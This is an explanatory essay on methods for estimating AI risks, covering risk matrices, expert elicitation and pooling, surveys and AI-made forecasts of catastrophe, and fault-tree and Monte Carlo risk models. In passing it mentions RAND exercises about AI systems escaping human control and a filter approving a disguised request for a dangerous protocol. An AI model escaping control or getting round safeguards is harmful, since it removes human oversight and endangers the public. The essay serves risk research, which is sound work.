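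A 65% chance of losing $10 million is then rated medium, as is a 10% chance of losing $65 million, and each has an expected loss of $6.5 million. A 37.5% chance of losing $37.5 million is rated low, but its expected loss is $14.1 million. For every harm on this list, the percentage chance and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 75. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and the harms in the low cell are the ones where the two numbers are closest. Every low harm on the list is therefore a larger risk than every medium one, so using the matrix to compare a low harm with a medium one always gives the wrong answer, while guessing at random would be right about half the time.

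Cox accepted that risk matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together, but warned, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that the opposite pattern "may be common in practice". Vatanpour and colleagues attribute this to organisations working hardest to prevent the worst events, which makes those events rarer.

AI harms probably follow the same pattern. Developers put their strongest safeguards on the most dangerous uses, such as help with weapons. A single error can cause a wrong refund, but a catastrophe usually requires several failures in a row. The list of harms is also selective, because a company will probably fix or withdraw a product that often causes enormous losses, and nobody bothers to list harms that are both rare and trivial. The remaining harms are mostly either frequent and small or rare and large, like the AI agent's failures in the earlier table.

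It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, as Cox would have predicted, but every infection in the medium category was a larger risk than every one in the low category. The matrix rated smaller risks above larger ones only after the researchers fitted a curve to the data and generated four extra points from it. Their severity figures were also judgements, on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The study supports Cox's mathematics, but it also suggests that a matrix with wide logarithmic bands can still put larger risks in higher categories when frequency and severity have a strong negative correlation.

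### How people read matrices

Even a well-built matrix is useful only if people understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments modelled on the UK National Risk Register, where each likelihood band covers chances five times higher than the one before. The participants, who matched the British population by age and sex, saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks or the effects of reducing them.

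In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw either a short text or one of three matrices. Their average scores out of 18 were 7.2 for the text, 7.6 for a standard matrix, 7.2 for a matrix with square cells, and 7.8 for a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right. Only the people who saw the logarithmic matrix scored significantly higher than those who saw the text, and the difference was small.

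The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the axes. Some participants saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Although the researchers told both groups that each band was five times the one before, the first group averaged 7.61 and the second 10.39. The gap remained after the researchers removed the questions people could answer just by reading the second group's labels. People apparently forget that a scale is multiplicative unless the labels keep showing it. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that the UK's 2020 register adopted the growing cells.

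These experiments tested members of the public on simple examples. In the first experiment, the format made no significant difference among participants who had used matrices before, but that group was small. Even with the better labels, people got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong.

Colours may also mislead people. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, even when a different choice would have reduced the risk more, and that highly numerate people were the most prone to this. In the company's matrix, cutting harm B's chance from 11% to 9.9% lowers its rating from high to medium and saves about $120,000 a year in expected losses. Cutting harm A's chance from 9% to 1.1% saves about $7.1 million a year but doesn't change its rating. The evidence for the colour effect is still preliminary. *Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes the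 conclusions of Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), who didn't find it consistently across different levels of impact.

### What the proposed repairs fix

Logarithmic bands, in which each step multiplies by the same amount, help the most. They let one grid cover both small and enormous losses, and they limit how wrong the ranking can be. In the company's matrix, a harm can outrank another that is up to ten times larger, but a harm rated low is never larger than one rated high. Negative correlation between likelihood and severity can still produce many reversals, but only between harms that differ by less than a factor of ten.

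This protection holds only if the steps are equal on both axes, the ratings follow the diagonals, and the top band has an upper limit. JPT describes a matrix whose highest band starts at $20 million, which puts a $20 million loss and a $50 billion oil spill in the same band. Narrower bands would shrink the errors further, but few people can estimate the chance of a new AI harm to within a factor of three.

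Defined anchors deal with a different objection, that users interpret the categories subjectively. Krisper gives an example from a car-safety standard, in which one exposure level means "a few times a year" for most drivers and the next means "once a month or more" for an average driver. Six times a year could be either, and a borderline choice can halve the work the manufacturer has to do. Numeric definitions would settle that case, but they don't help when the severity itself is uncertain, as Cox noted. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack has a 5% chance of happening and would cost $5 million nine times out of ten and $5 billion the tenth time. Two analysts could follow the anchors correctly and still disagree, because one who uses the typical cost would rate the attack low and one who uses the average cost, about $505 million, would rate it high.

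Plotting a range instead of a point would make that disagreement visible. If the chance of a harm is between 3% and 30% and the loss is between $20 million and $400 million, the range covers four cells, one rated medium and three rated high. This shows the uncertainty more accurately, but it makes ranking harder because the ranges for many AI harms would overlap. It is also unclear how best to draw such ranges, which Sutherland and colleagues left for future research.

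None of these changes makes a matrix suitable for setting budgets, because it leaves out what safeguards cost. Suppose $2 million would eliminate harm B and $1 million would cut harm A's chance by a third. If the company followed the colours, it would spend $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $1.21 million, although the $1 million measure would avoid $2.7 million. Krisper concludes that organisations should drop matrices and work with numerical ranges throughout. That seems right wherever an assessor can already give a chance and a loss, since multiplying them takes seconds. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices to inform decisions but not to make them, partly because they know of no good substitute when little is known beforehand about frequency or severity.

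Using a matrix only for triage, to decide which harms need a full calculation, avoids the budgeting problem. The matrix still needs well-designed bands and a grid large enough to include the rare catastrophes that matter most with AI. If a team placed harms correctly on the company's matrix and set aside only those in the low cells, it would never drop a harm with an expected loss above $1 million. With the PRA matrix, setting aside everything up to level 4 could mean dropping the scenario with 3 million deaths.

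## How are expert judgements collected, combined and checked?

A risk matrix and an expected loss both need a likelihood, but many AI harms have no record from which to estimate one. Analysts then turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining probability judgements from people who know the subject. An ordinary meeting does this badly because the first or most senior person to speak tends to influence the others, and most people give ranges that are too narrow. The Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model each try to limit these problems.

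### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes its usual steps. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of where the experts agree and differ, including the outliers' reasons. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle.

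Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack blacks out a regional power grid within five years. Their first answers are 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 30%. The others then learn from the summary that the fifth expert knows every operator in the region uses the same outdated control software. In the next round the answers are 4%, 5%, 3%, 8% and 20%, and the median rises from 2% to 5%. Here the panel has learned something, but the answers might have moved closer together in much the same way if the fifth expert had given no reason and the others had felt uneasy about being so far below 30%, so agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

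The method is also slow and can be expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. An American risk assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years, and few AI models stay on the market unchanged for that long.

Australian researchers developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) largely for ecology and biosecurity. Each expert first looks into the question alone and gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For quantities, experts also state how sure they are that the true value lies within their range. They then see each other's anonymous answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who checks that everyone understands the question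 the same way. Finally, each expert privately gives new answers, and the analyst combines them.

The analyst can use each expert's stated confidence to convert all the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 20 successful attacks, with 60% confidence in a range of 10 to 30, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60 to get a 90% range of 5 to 35. IDEA doesn't require the experts to agree. Its open discussion brings back some of the social pressure that Delphi avoids, though the final answers stay private.

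### Cooke's classical model

Neither procedure requires evidence that the experts estimate well. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991, the analyst tests them with "seed" questions about the same field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For cyber risk, a seed question might be how many ransomware attacks a national agency recorded last month.

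For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These split the possible answers into four ranges, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The gap between an expert's actual shares sᵢ and the ideal shares pᵢ is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

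The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap, I, at least this large by chance. For N questions, this is roughly the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. If an expert's counts over 20 questions are 3, 8, 6 and 3, then I is 0.161, 2NI is 6.43 and the score is 0.09.

An expert could get a respectable calibration score by giving enormous ranges. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rises as the ranges become narrower relative to the spread of everyone's answers. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight at all. With a cut-off of 0.05, three invented experts might come out like this:

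| Expert | Counts in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 1.2 | 88% |
| B | 3, 8, 6, 3 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 12% |
| C | 5, 5, 4, 6 | 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0% |

Eleven of the 20 true answers fell outside Expert C's 90% ranges, even though C sounds the most certain. Suppose the real question is whether a region will suffer more than 100 successful ransomware attacks next year, and A says 5%, B says 40% and C says 95%. The panel's combined answer is 47% with equal weights and 9% with Cooke's weights.

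That is a large change to base on 20 test questions. It makes sense if the seed questions resemble the real one, but C might be the only panellist who has studied the newest attack tools. The problem is worse for AI catastrophes, because there is no set of past ones to draw seed questions from. An analyst should still test experts on last year's fraud losses, but doing well on those questions may be weak evidence of how well they can judge an event that would kill millions.

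### Pooling the answers

An analyst without test scores still has to choose a rule for combining the estimates. Suppose three experts give 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The average is 7.0% and the median is 1%. A third rule converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), and takes their geometric mean. The odds are 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.0136, which converts back to a probability of 1.3%.

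Changing one answer shows what each rule responds to:

| Estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 0.14% | 1% |

The average depends mostly on the highest estimate and barely changes if the lowest is one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds changes a lot, and it becomes zero if any single estimate is zero. The median stays the same in both cases.

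No pooling rule is correct for every purpose. If one of the three experts is right and there is no way to tell which, the average is the proper probability to use for expected loss. For a harm costing $10 billion, the average gives an expected loss of about $700 million, and the median gives $100 million. If the high answer probably comes from a misunderstanding, the median is safer. When a published estimate doesn't name its pooling rule, a reader who assumes the wrong one could be off by a factor of seven, even with only three experts.

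### The study of 272 experts

The largest Delphi study of AI risk so far is by Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland, whose severity rubric appeared earlier. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through email invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 took part.

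The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over the five severity levels to forecast the next five years. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them. Experts rated only risks in their own areas, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

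They did this under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional safeguards against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These are four of the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual | 95% interval for the mean | With pragmatic mitigations |
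|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The intervals show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure whether such experts are right. Even with mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

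Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the 18 risks as independent, because they never asked for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If the categories overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 could be as low as 21.5%. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, it would be 85%.

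### Why another panel's figure is so much lower

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, has its own panel of experts, whom it surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among them. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that these experts put the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.3% by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. The 18 figures above range from more than 30 times to about 70 times the 2030 estimate.

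Much of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years, whereas the top level of the Delphi rubric starts at a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or a comparable intangible harm.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts expected a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, though medians don't multiply exactly. In the same survey, changing the definition of the event moved the estimate from 0.3% to about 16%.

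A million deaths lies between those two thresholds. If the probability falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in deaths, the institute's panel would give a million-death event about 1.5% by 2030, five times its figure for 800 million. This interpolation is crude, and it leaves out the other ways to reach the rubric's top level, such as a $100 billion loss.

Pooling accounts for another part of the difference, because Saeri and colleagues report means and the institute reports medians. In an earlier survey, the mean was more than three times the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 AI researchers surveyed gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

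The question format probably raised the Delphi figures too. The institute asked for the probability of one event, while Saeri and colleagues asked people to spread points over five boxes. Someone with no opinion who fills the boxes evenly gives catastrophe 20%, and someone who thinks the true chance is 0.05% might round it up to one point. The main Delphi results also assume no new safeguards, whereas the institute's 0.3% is a forecast without that assumption. Pragmatic mitigations reduce the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, so the assumption might explain a factor of up to 1.8 in the difference between the two studies.

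The selection of experts is the hardest part to measure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and that experts may be most worried about their own specialism. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Kauk puts the difference between such groups at roughly a factor of ten, but specialists aren't more pessimistic about every harm. In the institute's 2026 survey, superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% probability, while experts gave it 62%.

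| Difference in the Delphi study | Rough effect on the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One million deaths, not 800 million | × 5 | Interpolation between the institute's questions |
| Financial and intangible harms also count | Upwards, size unknown | None |
| Mean, not median | × 3 | The survey of 1,321 researchers |
| No new safeguards | Up to × 1.8 | The study's two scenarios |
| Points spread over five levels | Probably upwards, size unknown | None |
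| Risk specialists, some self-nominated | Up to about × 10 | Comparisons with superforecasters |

The three effects with better-grounded sizes multiply to 27, which would raise 0.3% to about 8%. So most of the gap to the 10% mark may not come from disagreement between the two groups about the world. However, the factors come from different surveys and could overlap. The difference in scope also works in the other direction, because each Delphi figure covers a single risk, while the institute's covers every way AI might cause a catastrophe. This estimate would be easy to improve. Anyone can recompute the results as medians from the data Saeri and colleagues have published, and either team could ask its own panel the other team's question.

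### Conditional forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Conditional forecasts, which estimate how a risk would change if something else happened, are more useful to a regulator than a single probability, which gives little basis for action. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that collected such forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They were surveyed about the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

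The median expert put the baseline risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Counting only the minimum toll, expected deaths rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. The generalists gave similar answers.

The experts also estimated that the risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove about 89% of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

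These answers don't isolate the effect of the capability. An expert who assumes that AI matches virologists by early 2026 may also imagine AI advancing fast in other ways, which may account for some of the extra risk. The estimate for safeguards is also a judgement, and it assumes that the measures work as intended. Trials with real people test part of this chain.

Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, in tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached another capability in the study, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

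The 0.3% baseline is no longer the right number to quote, because it came from people who thought the capability was years away. Their conditional answers suggest that their estimate should have been nearer 1.5% once the capability had arrived, before allowing for any new safeguards. Asking for conditional forecasts also had a practical advantage, because those forecasts still applied after the panel's forecast of AI progress turned out to be wrong.

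### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts scored

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

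| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate such forecasts are. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the domain experts' 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, both far worse than a 50% forecast.

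Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, which supports pooling forecasts and using the median to do so. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

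The tournament's designers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of extinction risk was close to zero. Karger and colleagues report that after four months of argument, with incentives to share the best case for each view, neither specialists nor superforecasters had persuaded the other side much. The domain experts were less wrong about AI benchmarks, but this is weak evidence for their greater pessimism. It rests on four related questions, and correctly predicting fast AI progress doesn't show that they are right about AI killing people.

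### Forecasts made by AI models

AI models can now produce such forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard, launched in September, that reports the median forecast of four models. The first four were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, and two Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The institute chose them for their scores on an index of general capability, with one model per family. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

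| AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | AI models, September 2026 | Expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The experts answered a similar but not identical question. The models' estimates differ considerably. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The dashboard also shows how the estimated risk depends on AI progress. When the estimates were made on the assumption that progress over the next six months would be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the combined estimate for 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

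The case for taking these numbers seriously is that AI systems have made accurate forecasts on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test with questions about economic and conflict data and about events on prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events.

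The human scores in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extends them statistically to the present. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these scores are no substitute for competing against people who are forecasting now. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

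A contest with current human forecasters produced a result similar to ForecastBench's. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, trailing by 12.08 points, so adding more forecasters to a pool doesn't help if most of them are weak.

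Good AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions, but it is doubtful that this carries over to catastrophes. Some of the top systems on ForecastBench are elaborate pipelines built for forecasting, while the risk dashboard uses four general models with search tools, so the accuracy record comes partly from systems the dashboard does not use. More importantly, forecasters have a base rate to start from and corrections to learn from when questions resolve within weeks, but they have neither for a catastrophe that has never happened.

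There is almost no way to check forecasts of rare catastrophes against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance and another gives it 3%. If none happens by then, the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03 (0.997 / 0.97). It would take about 100 independent questions of this kind, all ending without a catastrophe, before the record became hard to reconcile with 3%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. That is close to right for the absolute numbers, since an estimate of 0.47% shouldn't decide a policy that an estimate of 2% would reverse. The objection is weaker for conditional forecasts that rank safeguards, because a ranking can be correct even if every probability is too high or too low by the same factor.

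Agreement between models adds less confidence than agreement between people. Kauk asked 241 models, without web access, the question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models may largely be repeating an average of what people have written. If so, agreement between a panel of models and a panel of experts wouldn't confirm either panel's estimate, because the experts' views are already in the models' training data.

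AI panels look more promising for narrower quantities, such as the chance that an attacker with a given tool succeeds. Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi method with five AI panellists, each playing a different kind of expert, and another AI as facilitator. To check the panels against known answers, they ran a single round in which the panels predicted how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity tests, given other agents' results. The panels built on two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' results. However, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, so they were much too narrow to serve as 90% ranges.

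When AI panels repeated three human studies, they agreed with the experts on most quantities. They differed most on distant forecasts and open-ended counts, where every panel was least certain. One disagreement, about ransomware, came from an ambiguous question. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the AI panellists' reasons, and the estimates were consistent once they reworded the question and ran it again. Doing the same with a human panel would mean calling the experts back, so testing the wording on AI panellists first seems worthwhile even for someone who distrusts their numbers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were divided on whether AI panels could replace people. The workshop report adds that human experts disagree so much on these topics that their answers are themselves an uncertain standard for judging the AI panels.

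## How is a scenario turned into a number?

Even good experts struggle to estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted disaster directly, and critics who disagree can't tell which part of the reasoning to dispute. A risk model divides the question into smaller ones, such as how many criminals try, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. Some of these can be answered with data, and people can debate the others one at a time. Modelers first write scenarios that describe how a hazard leads to harm, then estimate the numbers.

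### Scenarios without numbers

A causal map uses arrows to connect each event to the events it can cause. Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to recommend drug doses. One arrow runs from a wrong weight in a patient's record to a wrong recommendation, a second from the recommendation to the pharmacist's check, and a third from the check to the patient. Drawing the map already shows that the pharmacist reads the same record as the AI, so one typing error can mislead both. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic version by Chin, which also rates each risk on seven dimensions, including intent and reach.

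In a tabletop exercise, people play officials, company staff or attackers and decide what to do as a disaster unfolds. This tests the response as well as the scenario. RAND has run such games about AI systems that escape human control. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) reports RAND's conclusion that governments lack a common framework for analysing and responding to such events.

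Exploratory scenarios describe several futures, such as one in which hospitals let AI systems prescribe on their own and one in which a doctor must approve every dose. Planners then look for measures that would work in all of them. They often leave out probabilities because a future can be worth preparing for even if it isn't the most likely one.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find harms that arise even when no part has failed. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives instructions and receives feedback, and asks when an instruction would be unsafe because it is missing, wrong or badly timed. At the hospital, the AI might correct a dose at 9:00 while the nurse's screen refreshes only at 9:30. Both work as designed, but the patient still gets the old dose. Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of a language model. In their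 example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the human who could overrule it acts too late.

These methods can produce far more scenarios than anyone can guard against. To choose between them, an analyst needs at least rough numbers.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. For a patient to receive a wrong dose, the AI's recommendation must be wrong, and both the hospital's software alert and the pharmacist must miss the error. These conditions meet at an AND gate, where the analyst multiplies the probabilities. The recommendation can be wrong because the model makes a mistake (0.1% of cases) or because the patient's record is wrong (0.2%). Those causes meet at an OR gate, where the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.999 × 0.998), or about 0.3%. If the alert misses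 5% of wrong doses and the pharmacist misses 10%, the result is 0.3% × 5% × 10%, or 15 wrong doses per million recommendations.

The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Every combination here includes failures by both the alert and the pharmacist, so improving either check makes every route to harm less likely.

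An event tree runs forwards, from a first event to its possible outcomes. If the hospital's AI makes a million recommendations a year, about 3,000 are wrong. The tree below shows what can follow from these errors, with an added step in which a nurse notices the symptoms early in 80% of cases.

| Stage | Errors stopped | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends a wrong dose | – | 3,000 |
| Alert catches 95% | 2,850 | 150 |
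| Pharmacist catches 90% | 135 | 15 |
| Nurse notices 80% in time | 12 | 3 |

The last three patients suffer serious harm. Analysts often join the two kinds of tree into a bow-tie diagram, with the causes of a critical event on the left and the consequences on the right.

Both trees treat the checks as unrelated, but in the causal map they are connected. A Bayesian network can include the connection because it gives the probability of each event for every state of the events that influence it. Suppose the alert misses 5% of errors and the pharmacist 10% when the record is right, but 50% and 60% when it is wrong. Of the 2,000 errors a year that come from wrong records, 600 now reach patients (2,000 × 0.5 × 0.6), along with 5 of the 1,000 that come from the model. That makes 605 a year, 40 times the fault tree's answer. The network can also be used to estimate the cause of a known outcome.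 If a patient has received a wrong dose, there is a 99% chance that the error came from a wrong record, so the hospital should spend on better records before it hires a second pharmacist.

This flexibility requires many probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, so they poorly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

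### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a Paris-based non-profit, published a method in December 2025 that combines these tools. Murray and colleagues developed it on cyberattacks and believe it also works for weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim this for diffuse harms such as bias or lost jobs.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Five levels of attacker, 16 economic sectors and seven types of attack already give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues therefore drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour those that are common or in which AI is likely to help most.

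The second step is to model each scenario using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the share of attempts that succeed and the damage per success. To estimate the share that succeed, the modellers divide an attack into the steps it needs. A ransomware group might get into a firm's network in 25% of attempts, spread through it in half of those cases, and lock the files in 40% of the cases where it spreads. Multiplying these gives a success rate of 5%. Besides AND and OR gates, the method has a CHOICE gate for routes that exclude each other, such as sending stolen data out over the network or having an insider carry it out on a USB stick.

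Dividing a scenario into small steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with a test of the AI. But each division commits the modeller to particular routes, and real attackers may find others. An expert asked only whether a state-backed group would get in can allow for all the routes at once.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues base it on past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, then ask a specialist to review it. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though they tested only one person.

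Step four connects the risk model to evidence about AI through key risk indicators, which are measurements analysts can use to infer a factor in the model. Trials of people working with and without AI would be more informative than test scores, but they are expensive and quickly go out of date. SaferAI therefore uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It looks for benchmarks that researchers trust, that resemble real attacks, and that the best AI models are still far from completing, then ranks their tasks by difficulty.

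In step five, experts estimate the uplift, following the IDEA protocol. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI is to develop a certain kind of malware, if a given task is the hardest the AI can solve. They repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Joining the answers gives a curve for each factor that relates it to benchmark performance, so analysts can read off a new estimate when a better AI model appears. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

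The sixth step combines the factors. In this invented example, AI raises attempts by half, the success rate from 5% to 7%, and damage by a tenth:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 | × 1 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 7% | × 1.4 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $23.1 million | × 2.31 |

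On a logarithmic scale, the extra attempts account for about 48% of the increase, the higher success rate for 40% and the greater damage for 11%. AI could raise the success rate from 5% to 7% by helping with only one step, for example by raising the chance of getting into the network from 25% to 35%.

### From single figures to ranges

Nobody knows these factors exactly. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure of each of three ranges: the groups will make between 750 and 3,000 attempts with AI, between 3.5% and 14% of attempts will succeed, and each success will cost between $73,000 and $660,000. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the errors are unrelated, 90% of the results will fall between about $5 million and $101 million. The median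 is still $23.1 million, but the average is about $34 million because combinations of high values raise it more than combinations of low values lower it.

An analyst who overrates AI's help with one factor may well overrate it with the others. If the errors in this example were perfectly correlated, the 90% range would widen to between $2 million and $277 million, and the average would rise to about $72 million. Murray and colleagues partly address this by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so that one person's high estimates are used together.

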